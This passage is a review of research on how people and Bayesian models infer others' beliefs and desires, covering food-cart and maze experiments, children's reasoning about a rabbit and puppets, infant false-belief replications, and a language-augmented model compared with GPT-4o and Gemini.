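1. A cannot be in the north. If it were open, he would have eaten there at once, and if it were closed, he would not have come back to it.
2. C cannot be in the north either. He would only settle for C after finding both A and B closed, and he never looked in the east hall.
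3. So B is in the north. He left it to look for A, and came back without checking the east, so he must have found A closed in the west. C is in the east.

Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and the model's inference matched theirs. Both were less certain about a longer path in which the person looked north, west and east before returning west. Three of the six arrangements fit that path, depending on which carts were closed.

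The 176 participants judged 19 paths, some complete and some cut short. BToM's predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for TrueBelief, 0.61 for MotionHeuristic and 0.46 for NoCost. The confidence intervals for the three alternatives are wide, but all lie entirely below BToM's. TrueBelief can again explain each change of direction only as a mistake.

MotionHeuristic performs poorly in this experiment even with 48 weights fitted to the task, which strengthens the authors' reply about the first experiment. The movement cues that seemed enough to judge the student's beliefs are not enough to work out what someone has seen. But this experiment doesn't test whether people infer beliefs and desires together, because participants already knew the person's preferences.

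### When people bother to watch

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells us what a stranger wants, and watching takes time. A shopper looking for flour might find it by following another customer, but that customer might be looking for pet food. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a computer game to study the choice between following someone else and searching alone.

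Players moved around a grid to reach a treasure chest, which might be behind a coloured barrier. To get through, they needed an amulet from a wizard of the same colour, but only one wizard of each colour had it. Other characters were heading for chests of their own. On each turn, players lost 3 points if they took a step, or 1 point if they watched a character take one. They lost 5 points each time they tried a wizard. An expert character knew which wizard had the amulet, so watching its path could save a player several wrong guesses. But if the expert was heading for a chest with no barrier, it had no reason to visit a wizard.

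Ying and colleagues propose that people compare the expected cost of exploring now with the expected cost of watching first. They write the second cost as

Q = Σᵢ pᵢ · (c · Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each *i* is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and believes, and pᵢ is its probability given the character's moves so far. *c* is the cost of watching one step. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch before learning which wizard has the amulet, or learning that the hypothesis is wrong. Cᵢ is the cost of the exploring the player would still have to do afterwards. The observer computes the probabilities by inverse planning and keeps watching as long as Q is lower than the cost of exploring immediately.

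Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the player would lose 45 points by exploring now. There is a 50% chance that the expert is heading to the right wizard, in which case watching for six steps would reduce the remaining loss to 30. Otherwise the expert wants a different chest, which would become clear after two steps and leave the player facing the original loss of 45. Watching first then has an expected loss of 0.5 × (6 + 30) + 0.5 × (2 + 45) = 41.5, so the player should watch. If the chance that the expert needs the wizard fell to 10%, the expected loss from watching first would be 45.9, and the player should start exploring instead.

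The researchers ran four experiments with 321 participants and analyzed data from 298 of them. They began with one expert and one chest, then added more chests, a second expert, and finally a novice character who had to try wizards one by one. The researchers set all the model's parameters in advance, and its predictions of how long people would watch each character had correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with the actual averages.

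The researchers also tested three reduced models. One includes reasoning about the characters' goals and beliefs but not the cost of watching, and it tends to watch for too long. Another includes the costs but not the reasoning about goals. The third includes neither. They compared the models across all four experiments using a measure of agreement that, unlike a correlation, penalises a model for being consistently too high or too low. The full model scored 0.89 and the others 0.21 or less.

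In the last experiment, whether people watched the expert or the novice depended on the map. On a map with few wizards and a novice standing next to one of them, they watched the novice, whose next moves would show whether that wizard had the amulet. When there were many wizards, and ruling out one hardly helped, they watched the expert. A rule such as "copy whoever knows most" would not predict this change.

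Unlike participants in the rating experiments, players were not asked what the characters wanted or believed, yet they behaved as if they had worked it out because doing so saved them points. They also had to infer the characters' goals, which participants in the food-cart experiment already knew. For most of the game, though, the characters' beliefs are simple. Only the novice can be wrong about the amulet. An expert's belief about it is always true, so a player who works out that belief has found the amulet.

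The comparison is also limited because all three alternatives are versions of Ying and colleagues' own model with parts removed. They did not test the rival accounts they criticise, in which people weigh a source by how reliable it has been. Players also watched more than the model predicts. In particular, they occasionally looked at the less useful character when, according to the model, they should have ignored it. The researchers suggest that players may have been guarding against misreading the characters, or may just have been curious. Because Tenenbaum is one of the authors, the study is not independent support either.

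### A cheaper observer

Pöppel and Kopp (2019) come from a different group, at Bielefeld University, and are more sceptical in *Satisficing Mentalizing*. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. They accept that Bayesian models match people's judgments of carefully designed animations, but doubt that an observer with limited time should consider every combination of belief and desire. They also point out that most researchers had tested such models on invented behaviour.

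In an online experiment, 122 people each steered a figure through up to six mazes, producing 687 complete paths. Each maze had up to four exits, and the instructions set the goal. In one condition, players saw the whole maze and a single exit. In another, they saw the whole maze and all four exits, but an exit's colour stayed hidden until it was in the figure's line of sight, so they had to search for the right one. In the third, they saw where the exit was but only the part of the maze near the figure.

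When players could see everything, more than 83% of their paths were within 20% of the shortest possible length, compared with fewer than 8% when they had to search for the right exit. An observer who assumed that the searching players knew where their exit was would have judged most of them to be very poor navigators.

Pöppel and Kopp then used several models to predict the next move along each path. Their "full" model covers 192 combinations of four possible goals, 24 arrangements of the exits that the player might believe in, and two possible states of knowledge about the walls. There are about 10⁷⁸ ways to place walls on a grid of that size, so they simplified drastically by assuming that a player either knows the maze or treats every unseen square as open. Their specialised models reduce computation by assuming that the player knows the walls, the exits or both.

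Pöppel and Kopp recommend a model that switches between the specialised ones. It starts with the simplest, which considers only the four goals and assumes that the player knows everything. Each move adds its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current model gave it, to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the switching model checks which specialised model best explains the whole path so far and adopts it. The threshold then rises by half to avoid constant rechecking. Pöppel and Kopp compare this to a human tendency to assume that others know what we know until something they do surprises us.

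The table gives the average total surprise per path, where lower is better.

| Model | All paths | Everything visible | Searching for the exit | Maze hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 43.7 | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 |
| Assumes the player knows everything | 47.8 | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 |
| Switching model | 34.2 | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 |

The switching model had the best average score overall and took an average of 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 33 for the full model. It predicted at least as well as the full model on 85% of the paths, although scores varied widely from path to path. The full model gives weight to too many possibilities. Early in a walk, some combination of goal and belief can explain almost any move, so the model can't make confident predictions.

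The result is different for players who were searching for the exit, whose situation is closest to the hungry student's because they knew what they wanted but not where it was. For these players, the full and switching models have nearly the same average, and the observer that assumes the player knows everything does far worse than either. So the saving comes mainly from not reasoning about mistaken or incomplete beliefs when the player has none, and an observer still has to be able to reason about them when they matter.

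The comparison is also a doubtful test of joint inference. As Pöppel and Kopp write it, their full model keeps separate probabilities for the player's goal, beliefs about the exits and beliefs about the walls, and multiplies them to predict the next move. It therefore doesn't record which goals go with which beliefs, like the observer with separate lists in the food-truck example. It also starts by treating all 24 arrangements of the exits as equally likely beliefs, even though players in two of the three conditions could see where their exit was. A joint observer that initially gave more weight to accurate beliefs might predict confidently early on and still recognise a player who was lost, though it would need more computing time than the switching model.

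## What children infer when a rabbit looks for a missing fruit

Adults who watched the student turn back from the Lebanese truck inferred that he wanted a truck that wasn't there. *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences* (Richardson, Baker and colleagues, 2012) tested whether young children can make this kind of inference, using a short animation about a hungry rabbit. The analysis included 103 children aged three to six, recruited at a children's museum, and 54 adults.

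The rabbit stands by a tree with three fruits on it, says he wants "that one", and points too vaguely for anyone to tell which he means. He knocks all three down, and they roll away while he is still facing the tree. Fruit 3 stops where he can see it. Fruits 1 and 2 roll behind a wall that is too high for him to see over, and Fruit 1 keeps going until it has left the scene. He then takes one of three paths, and each participant saw only one of them:

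- **No Check.** He goes straight to Fruit 3.
- **Check Stay.** He passes Fruit 3, goes around the wall and takes Fruit 2.
- **Check Turn.** He passes Fruit 3, goes around the wall, sees Fruit 2, and comes back to take Fruit 3.

At the end of the film, all three fruits roll within the rabbit's reach. The researchers then asked viewers which fruit was his favourite and which he liked least, but not what he had believed. If a viewer who saw the Check Turn path named Fruit 1 as the favourite, the researchers took this to mean that the viewer thought the rabbit had been looking for it behind the wall.

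### Three models of the rabbit

Richardson and colleagues compared the answers with three models. In the outcome-only model, whatever the rabbit takes is his favourite, regardless of his path. In the desire-only model, based on Goodman and colleagues' copy theorist, he weighs the value of each fruit against the effort of reaching it and acts on where the fruits really are. The third model is a version of BToM in which he is unsure at first whether both, one or neither of the hidden fruits is behind the wall, and finds out when he looks. In the last two models, his favourite is worth 15, the next fruit 5 and the last 1, while the effort of each path is between 1.5 and 3 steps, plus 0.25 for the time spent checking.

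The last two models differ on the Check Turn path. The desire-only model assumes the rabbit knows that Fruit 1 is gone. On that assumption his detour makes no sense, and only his choice of Fruit 3 over Fruit 2 is informative. Three of the six possible rankings fit that choice: 3-2-1, 3-1-2 and 1-3-2. Fruit 3 comes first in two of them and Fruit 2 comes last in two, so under this model Fruit 3 is most likely the favourite and Fruit 2 most likely the least liked.

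An observer who allows for the rabbit's uncertainty can also infer that he walked past Fruit 3 because he hoped to find something better behind the wall. He must have hoped for Fruit 1, since he turned down Fruit 2. Unless he chose by mistake, the only ranking that fits his actions is 1-3-2.

All age groups answered similarly for the two simpler paths, choosing Fruit 3 as the favourite on No Check and Fruit 2 on Check Stay. On Check Turn, most of the three- and four-year-olds chose Fruit 3, as if the detour had not happened. Five- and six-year-olds were somewhat more likely to choose Fruit 1, and adults were more likely still.

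The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and each group's answers on all three paths.

| Model | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Desire only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Beliefs and desires (BToM) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Some of these differences are too small to mean much. For the youngest group, the correlation is 0.902 for the outcome-only model and 0.898 for the desire-only model. For adults, it is 0.943 for BToM and 0.920 for the desire-only model. Each correlation is calculated from 18 proportions, which are the shares of participants choosing each of the three fruits as favourite or least favourite on each of the three paths. With 18 independent points, a correlation of 0.92 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.97, and these points aren't independent, because the proportions for each question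 add up to one.

The trends across ages are clearer. As participants get older, the outcome-only model fits worse and BToM fits better, while the desire-only model fits about equally well at every age. The desire-only model can fit well even with adults because it and BToM make nearly the same predictions for the two simpler paths.

The answers on Check Turn are therefore better evidence than the overall correlations. On that path, older participants were more likely to name Fruit 1 as the favourite (p = 0.029) and less likely to name it as the least favourite (p = 0.021). But only about 60 people saw this path, around 20 per age group. The analysis also treats age as continuous and seems to include the adults, so it doesn't establish a change between three and six. Richardson and colleagues didn't test anyone between six and adulthood, so they couldn't say when children reach the adult level.

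A viewer could also answer "Fruit 1" without thinking about beliefs, by eliminating Fruit 3 because the rabbit walked past it and Fruit 2 because he walked away from it. Asking viewers what the rabbit had expected to find would have helped to rule out this explanation.

### Why younger children might ignore the detour

Richardson and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that children's theory of mind gets richer with age, and that inferring a belief and a desire together requires a richer theory than predicting an action from a known belief and desire. The second is that children come to expect other people to act more efficiently. A three-year-old who doesn't expect a rabbit to take the shortest path has no reason to ask why he took a longer one. The third is that younger children can already reason about the rabbit's beliefs, but lack the executive control (the ability to direct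 attention and hold back an obvious response) to consider more than the fruit he ends up with.

Some evidence goes against the efficiency explanation. Studies cited by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that infants expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort. In a doctoral thesis, Varga found that infants also expect agents to look for information efficiently. The infants looked longer when an agent chose the less informative of two actions that took equal effort. If infants have these expectations, a four-year-old should be able to see a trip around a wall as a search, although researchers disagree about what infants' looking times mean.

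A few changes to the experiment could help to separate the three explanations. If executive control is the problem, it should help to stop the film when the rabbit turns away from Fruit 2, before he reaches Fruit 3. If children don't expect efficiency, it should help to point out that he went the long way round and ask why. If they have trouble with beliefs, neither change should help much, but telling them that he thinks both hidden fruits are behind the wall should. The researchers could also give each child a false-belief task and a test of executive control, and see which better predicts the answer on Check Turn. None of these tests would completely isolate one explanation. For example, asking a child why the rabbit went the long way also draws attention to the path.

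### Agents who don't know what they like

The rabbit knows which fruit he wants, but a person trying a fruit for the first time may not. *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, by Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, reports seven experiments that tested whether four- and five-year-olds allow for this. The first four concern ignorance about rewards, and the other three concern ignorance about costs. The experiment with the puppet who said "yuck" after tasting a rambutan is the second.

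| | What the puppets did | What children had to work out | Expected answer | Same answer in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both chose the same fruit, but only one had tasted it before | Who said "yum" and who said "yuck" | 16 of 16 | – |
| 2 | Both chose the same fruit; one liked it and one didn't | Who had never tasted it | 12 of 16, then 12 of 16 in a repeat | – |
| 3 | Both chose the same fruit, but only one had tasted it before | Who changed her mind | 15 of 16 | – |
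| 4 | Both chose the same fruit, then one switched | Who had never tasted it | 13 of 16 | – |
| 5 | Both chose a tomato up a long flight of stairs over corn within easy reach, but only one knew about the stairs | Who really likes tomatoes | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| 6 | One chose a tomato up the stairs, the other an identical one within easy reach | Who didn't know about the stairs | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
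| 7 | Both chose the tomato up the stairs, then one found out about the stairs | Who changed her mind | 13 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

In the control conditions, the researchers put the stairs behind the other door, or put the tomato at the foot of the stairs so that they didn't matter. They did this to check that children weren't just picking the puppet who had done more, or the one whose door the question mentioned.

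A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the first answer makes sense. Suppose a puppet has a 50% chance of liking each of two fruits. If she has tasted both, she picks one she likes if there is one. She likes her choice 75% of the time, because she dislikes both fruits only 25% of the time. A puppet who has tasted neither can only guess, so she likes her choice 50% of the time. If one puppet says "yum" and the other says "yuck", the odds that the experienced one said "yum" are 0.75 × 0.5 to 0.25 × 0.5, or three to one.

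The odds are the same for the reverse question, where children hear the reactions and must infer who was inexperienced. Yet all 16 children answered the first question as expected, compared with 24 of 32 for the reverse. In *Beliefs about desires*, an earlier report of the four fruit experiments, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues took this as a hint that children find it easier to predict an outcome from what someone knows than to infer what someone knew from the outcome.

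The stairs experiments provide weaker evidence individually, because the difference between the test and the control was not statistically significant in any of the three (p = 0.11, 0.22 and 0.14). Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that the controls were only meant to rule out simpler strategies, which would have led children to give the same answer reliably in both conditions. When the three experiments are pooled, 41 of 48 answers were as expected in the tests, compared with 27 of 48 in the controls, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

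In the control for the fifth experiment, the stairs were instead on the way to the corn, and both puppets chose the tomato, which was easy to reach. The puppet who knew about the stairs might have preferred tomatoes, had no preference, or preferred corn but not wanted to climb. The other puppet had no such reason to avoid the corn, so her choice is stronger evidence of her tastes. Adults in an online survey drew this conclusion, but children answered at chance. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that children can test one simple explanation against what they see, but have trouble weighing several at once. A Bayesian observer always has to weigh several, so the children's success in the tests doesn't mean they do everything the model does.

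Children might also be using a simpler rule, that ignorant people get things wrong. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that this rule makes the wrong prediction for the same control. If the uninformed puppet must be wrong, she thinks the stairs lead to the tomato, so children should conclude that she really likes tomatoes. They compared the two accounts using a model of the children's answers. Their own account came out more than 1,000 times as likely when they estimated random error from the number of children who failed the memory questions. The ratio fell to 12 when they gave each account the error rate that fit best, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how the error rate is set. In the earlier report, they also raised the possibility that children expect newcomers to enjoy trying things. That could explain why a newcomer would switch fruits, but not why she would be the one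 to say "yuck".

### Beliefs about one's own desires

These experiments complicate the division of the mind into beliefs and desires. In the food-truck model, the student may be wrong about which trucks are on campus, but he knows exactly how much he would enjoy each lunch. His utilities go straight into his decision. If he had never eaten Korean food, he would have to act on a guess about his own enjoyment. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues write the quantity that such an agent maximises as

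E[U(S, A)] = E[R(S)] − E[C(A)]

where R(S) is the reward of reaching outcome S, C(A) is the cost of the actions A that lead there, and E stands for the agent's own expectation. Her choice depends on these expectations, so it shows what she thinks she will like. Whether she does like it is a further question.

The observer now has to infer three things instead of two: what the agent believes about the world, what she believes about her own rewards, and what those rewards are. Someone who picks a rambutan may know she loves them, may mistakenly think she does, or may just be curious. The observer can't distinguish these explanations from the choice alone, but can use her reaction after tasting it and whether she picks it again.

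One way to keep the existing mathematics is to treat the agent's tastes as part of the hidden state of the world. Tasting a fruit then counts as an observation, like looking behind a building, and the agent updates her belief about her own tastes by Bayes' rule. But this makes a desire one of the things the agent has beliefs about, rather than something separate that combines with a belief to produce an action. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues identify this as a component missing from the 2017 BToM model.

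### Do children understand desires first?

On Check Turn, the youngest children seemed to consider what the rabbit wanted but not what he thought. This fits the standard view that children learn to reason about desires before beliefs, which Poulin-Dubois (2025) repeats in a survey of the field, *Theory of Mind in Childhood*. Steglich-Petersen and Michael illustrate this view with a 1990 experiment by Wellman and Woolley, who told two-year-olds stories with cardboard characters. Of the children, 85% answered correctly on all three trials when a character's desire differed from their own, compared with 45% when the character's belief differed from theirs.

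Some psychologists doubt that such young children understand desires as subjective. A child might think it is simply good for her mother to eat broccoli and good for herself to eat crackers, without understanding that two people can want opposite things from the same event. In a study by Moore and colleagues, children played a puzzle game against a puppet, and sometimes the child and the puppet needed cards of different colours. Three-year-olds often said the puppet wanted the card that they themselves needed.

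Rakoczy and colleagues replied that the game was too complicated, since children had to work out the puppet's wish from the state of its puzzle while holding back their own. They ran simpler tests, including one in which two characters in the same boat quarrelled about which way to go. Three-year-olds were much better at recognising these incompatible desires than at false-belief tasks. In another test, three-year-olds still had trouble saying how the characters would feel, so some doubt remains.

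Steglich-Petersen and Michael argue that children reason about desires before beliefs because desire reasoning is useful sooner. Suppose Bob sees Sally open a cookie jar. He can explain this by her desire for cookies and his own belief that there are cookies in the jar, without considering her beliefs. This is the true-belief observer's strategy, and it works whenever Bob and Sally agree about the facts. People usually do agree about the nearby objects that small children mostly care about. But if Bob knew only that Sally believed there were cookies in the jar, he couldn't predict whether she would open it. A child who reasons only about desires will do well on the rabbit's two simpler paths and go wrong on Check Turn, as the youngest children did. The argument doesn't explain why belief reasoning should take until about age four.

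The researchers also argue that children find beliefs harder than desires for reasons beyond having to set aside their own view of things. Children in the desire experiments had to set aside their own wishes, and they managed that much better.

### Infants and false beliefs

Other researchers argue that children understand beliefs much earlier than the standard view allows. Scott, Roby and Smith, in *False-belief understanding in the first years of life*, describe the 2005 experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon that began this debate. Fifteen-month-olds watched a woman put a toy watermelon in a green box. While she was away, the toy moved to a yellow box. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box than if she reached into the green one, as though they expected her to act on her false belief. If she had seen the toy move, the pattern reversed.

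A later study by Buttelmann and colleagues comes closer to joint inference. A man put a toy in one of two boxes and left the room. The experimenter moved the toy to the other box and locked both. The man then came back and tried to open the empty one. Most 18-month-olds helped by going to the box with the toy in it. If he had watched the toy being moved, they went to the empty box instead. His action was the same in both cases, so the infants seem to have inferred different desires from it, depending on what he believed. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, similarly found that toddlers preferred a helper who meant to make a toy accessible, even when a false belief led it to open the wrong box.

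If infants can do this, it is puzzling that three-year-olds fail when an experimenter asks them where Sally will look. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) describe one possible answer, that a direct question about a hypothetical action uses up the mental resources a toddler would need to think about the false belief. Sceptics prefer simpler explanations of the infant results. Infants may have learned that people look for things where they last saw them, or they may look longer at the yellow box because the woman has never reached there before. Scott and colleagues reply that neither idea explains all the findings, and that novelty can't explain why infants help.

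In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported a central finding, that 25-month-olds look in advance towards the place where a mistaken person will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to replicate this in 48 two- and three-year-olds, and again in 78 children aged 25 months. Kaltefleiter (2022) found that children in a large study performed above chance in one false-belief condition and below chance in another.

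*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of 160 toddlers with materials as close as possible to the originals. Two of the researchers from the original study took part. Only about half of the toddlers looked in advance to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. The method therefore couldn't test whether toddlers understand false beliefs, and the result doesn't show that they lack this understanding.

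ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories, therefore began by testing something simpler, whether people distinguish knowledge from ignorance. The results appeared in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Renée Baillargeon, a co-author of the 2005 study. Participants watched animations in which one character chased another who had hidden, and the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other was. The 703 adults looked in advance to the hiding place more when the chaser knew, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not.

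Zimmer, who worked on the project, reports in a doctoral thesis that the toddlers looked towards the true hiding place in both conditions, as a true-belief observer would, but did so even more when the chaser was ignorant. Neither account of early theory of mind predicts that. Zimmer suggests that timing differences between the two versions, or the demands of the task, may explain this.

The study did not test false beliefs, so it can't settle whether infants understand them. More participants might not settle it either. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ten years of such projects, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that larger samples don't show whether a longer look means surprise, interest, confusion or preference. Richardson and colleagues had suggested showing the rabbit film to infants, and thought success would be particularly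 strong evidence that infants reason about mental states. Failure would be much harder to interpret, because many toddlers don't reliably look ahead even when an agent's beliefs make no difference.

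## Inferring beliefs and desires from faces, statements and physical traces

In most of the experiments so far, observers saw where an agent went but not how the agent felt on arriving. An exception is the puppet who said "yuck" after tasting a rambutan, since children could learn something from her reaction that they could not learn from her choice. An agent chooses based on both beliefs and desires, but reacts after learning the outcome, and the reaction depends on how that outcome compares with what the agent wanted and expected.

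### Reactions to an outcome

Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational inference of beliefs and desires from emotional expressions*, tested what people can infer about an agent's beliefs and desires from her emotional reactions. In four experiments, they varied whether the agent wanted an outcome, whether she expected it, and whether she caused it or only watched it happen. Participants saw either her reaction to the actual outcome alone or her reactions to both the expected and actual outcomes.

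Participants could tell what the person wanted in every experiment, but their success at inferring her beliefs varied. When she only watched the outcome, it depended on whether they had seen one of her reactions or both. When she caused the outcome, it also depended on how probable her action was, given what she wanted and believed. If the action was improbable, participants failed to infer her beliefs even after seeing both reactions. A Bayesian model's predictions correlated with participants' judgments at 0.95 or higher in every experiment.

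A calculation with invented numbers shows why a rational observer would have the same difficulty. Anna is about to get either soup or salad. She wants one and expects one, and the observer initially treats the four combinations of desire and expectation as equally likely. In 90% of cases, her face correctly shows whether she is pleased. The soup arrives and she looks pleased. The probability that she wanted soup rises to 0.90, but the probability that she expected it stays at 0.50, because someone who wants soup is pleased to get it whether or not she expected it.

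Suppose the observer also saw Anna a moment earlier, when she thought she knew what was coming, and she looked unhappy. From that look alone, the observer can infer that she expected the dish she didn't want, but not which dish that was. Similarly, the student's walk around the building showed that his belief and desire matched, but not which truck they were about. Once the observer learns from the second look that Anna wanted soup, the observer can infer from the first that she expected salad.

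| Wanted | Expected | Unhappy beforehand | Pleased by the soup | Posterior if she only watched | Posterior if she ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Soup | Soup | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Salad | Soup | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Salad | Salad | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

If she only watched, the probability that she expected salad is 0.82. The last column is for the case where Anna ordered the dish herself, from a menu in a language she barely reads. People seldom order something they expect not to want, so suppose that the chance of her order is 0.1 when her expectation and desire conflict and 0.9 when they agree. The observer is still 90% sure that she wanted soup, but the probability that she expected salad falls back to 0.50, because her order suggests that she didn't expect it, while her first look suggests that she did.

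So the participants' failure with improbable actions need not be a lapse in reasoning. However, the example leaves out surprise. If a single expression showed surprise clearly, observers would not need to see an earlier one. Seeing two expressions helped, which suggests that people could not read surprise reliably enough from one. The calculation also assumes that people's expressions show what they feel. A polite guest who smiles at every dish would mislead an observer about her desires and, through them, her beliefs.

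### Turning a sentence into a formula

In the food-truck experiments, participants rated fixed possibilities on a scale. People ordinarily describe beliefs in a much wider range of ways, such as saying that someone thinks the key might be in the drawer or doesn't know that the shop has closed. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that scores such sentences against what an agent does. The sentences come from observers rather than the agent, so the evidence is still the agent's path, but observers can describe the agent's beliefs in finer detail than the rating scales allowed.

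The agent is a player in a maze who wants one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors. Each door needs a key of the same colour, and each key works only once. Two or three boxes may contain keys. The player can see the whole maze except the insides of the boxes, and may be right, wrong or unsure about what the boxes contain.

A language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, first translates the sentence into a formula. A grammar restricts its output to well-formed formulas. Each formula is a claim about the probability that the player assigns to some statement about the boxes. Words such as "might" and "must" correspond to thresholds on that probability. The table shows translations of several sentences about a key in box 1.

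| The player ... | Condition on the player's probabilities |
|---|---|
| thinks the key might be in box 1 | P(box 1) is at least 0.20 |
| thinks it is likely in box 1 | P(box 1) is at least 0.70 |
| believes it is in box 1 | P(box 1) is at least 0.75 |
| thinks it must be in box 1 | P(box 1) is at least 0.95 |
| knows it is in box 1 | P(box 1) is at least 0.75, and the key is there |
| thinks it is more likely in box 1 than in box 2 | P(box 1) is greater than P(box 2) |

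The language model translates sentences into an intermediate language with terms for believing, knowing, "might" and so on, and a fixed set of definitions then converts those terms into these inequalities between probabilities. On 125 test sentences, 91% of the translations into the intermediate language were correct, counting reasonable alternatives. When Ying and colleagues had the same model translate directly into inequalities, only 42% were correct, although the two notations can express the same claims.

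### Scoring the sentence

The observer considers every combination of a goal, an arrangement of keys and an initial belief. To limit the number of combinations, Ying and colleagues divide the player's belief into three equal portions and assign each portion to one of the possible arrangements. With four goals and three arrangements, there are 10 possible initial beliefs and 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 combinations. With nine arrangements, there are 165 possible initial beliefs and 5,940 combinations. A variant of the Sequential Inverse Plan Search algorithm updates the probability of every combination after each move.

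To calculate those updates, the model must predict how the player would move under each combination. For every arrangement that the player thinks possible, it finds the shortest route to the gem as though the player knew that arrangement. It then averages the route lengths, weighted by the player's belief, and applies a softmax rule. This takes much less computation than solving a POMDP, but it gives the player no reason to go somewhere just to look, as the hungry student might go to a window. That probably matters little in this game, because the player has to walk up to a box anyway to take a key out of it.

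To score a sentence, the observer adds up the posterior probabilities of all the combinations in which its formula is true. Ying and colleagues then adjust the total to what it would be if the sentence had started with a 50% chance of being true. Without this adjustment, a vague sentence such as "the player thinks a key might be in box 1, 2 or 3" would get a high score even before the player moved, because it is true under so many possible beliefs.

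Consider a simplified example, again with invented details. The player stands in the middle of a corridor with box 1 at the left end and box 2 at the right. A red key is in one of them. One gem is behind a red door, and the other is in the open just before box 1. The player wants one of the two gems and believes the key is in box 1 with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives eight combinations of goal and belief. A wrong turn wastes two moves. With Ying and colleagues' fitted β of about 2.8, a player who wants the locked gem turns left with probability 0.003, 0.13, 0.87 or 0.997, respectively, for the four beliefs. A player who wants the open gem turns left with probability 0.997 whatever he believes.

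| The player ... | At the start | After turning left | After passing the open gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| thinks the key is more likely in box 1 than in box 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| believes the key is in box 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| thinks the key might be in box 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Turning left is weak evidence about his belief, because he may just want the open gem. Walking past that gem rules out this explanation, and the scores move further from 0.50. If he had picked it up, all three scores would have returned to 0.50, since his route would have had nothing to do with the key. Even at the end, the comparison scores higher than the outright belief, because a player who only slightly favours box 1 will usually try it first.

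An observer can also judge what the player believed earlier. If the player opens box 1 and finds it empty, he can no longer think the key is there, but he may have thought so at first. Ying and colleagues found that people's ratings changed in this way. In one maze, a player first walked away from box 3, and participants thought it fairly likely that he believed it was empty. After he found box 2 empty and turned back towards box 3, they lowered that rating. They lowered their rating for his initial belief less, since he might have thought box 3 less promising than box 2 without thinking it was empty.

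Dividing beliefs into three portions makes the scale coarse. The player can give a claim a probability of 2/3 or 1 but nothing in between, and ruling out an arrangement never produces a value in that gap. The separate thresholds for "likely", "believes", "certain" and "must" all lie in the gap, so for simple claims about a box, the model cannot distinguish a player who thinks something is likely from one who is certain of it.

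### Testing the language model of belief

Ying and colleagues first asked 42 people to watch the player and write sentences about what he believed, both at that moment and at the start. They kept 469 sentences after removing people who had not followed the instructions and sentences that didn't fit the task. Another 198 people then rated selected sentences from 1 to 7 at several points in each animation, and the researchers excluded 12 of them for doing badly at guessing the player's goal. Each of the 20 mazes had five sentences about current beliefs and five about initial beliefs. Two of every five came from other mazes and were meant to be implausible.

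The table gives each model's correlation with the average ratings.

| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| No planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| True-belief observer | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The "no planning" observer assumes that the player just tries to get physically closer to his gem. It therefore can't use a trip to a box in the other direction to infer what he hoped to find in it, so it fails on initial beliefs. It does better on current beliefs because it still tracks what the player has seen.

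The two commercial language models did best when given an image or video, a written account of the player's moves, and people's ratings of the four other sentences for the same maze. GPT-4o still gave scores of 0.8 or more to many sentences that people thought quite unlikely. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of what newer models can do.

The full model also had an advantage, since Ying and colleagues chose β and the thresholds to maximise its correlation with these same ratings. To test how much this mattered, they searched within 0.2 of the thresholds' starting values for those that gave the worst fit, and the correlation was still 0.71. But this check is weaker than it looks, because the beliefs are so coarse that most changes to a threshold don't affect which beliefs satisfy it.

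A second test used all 469 sentences and needed no ratings. The researchers scored each sentence for the animation it described and for others in which the player took a different path through the same maze. The full model gave the correct animation a higher score for 71% of the sentences about current beliefs and 70% of those about initial beliefs. GPT-4o did so for 59% and 38%. Ties counted as errors, and GPT-4o had to answer in whole numbers from 1 to 7, so ties may explain part of the gap. Some of the full model's errors were on sentences that were plausible for both paths.

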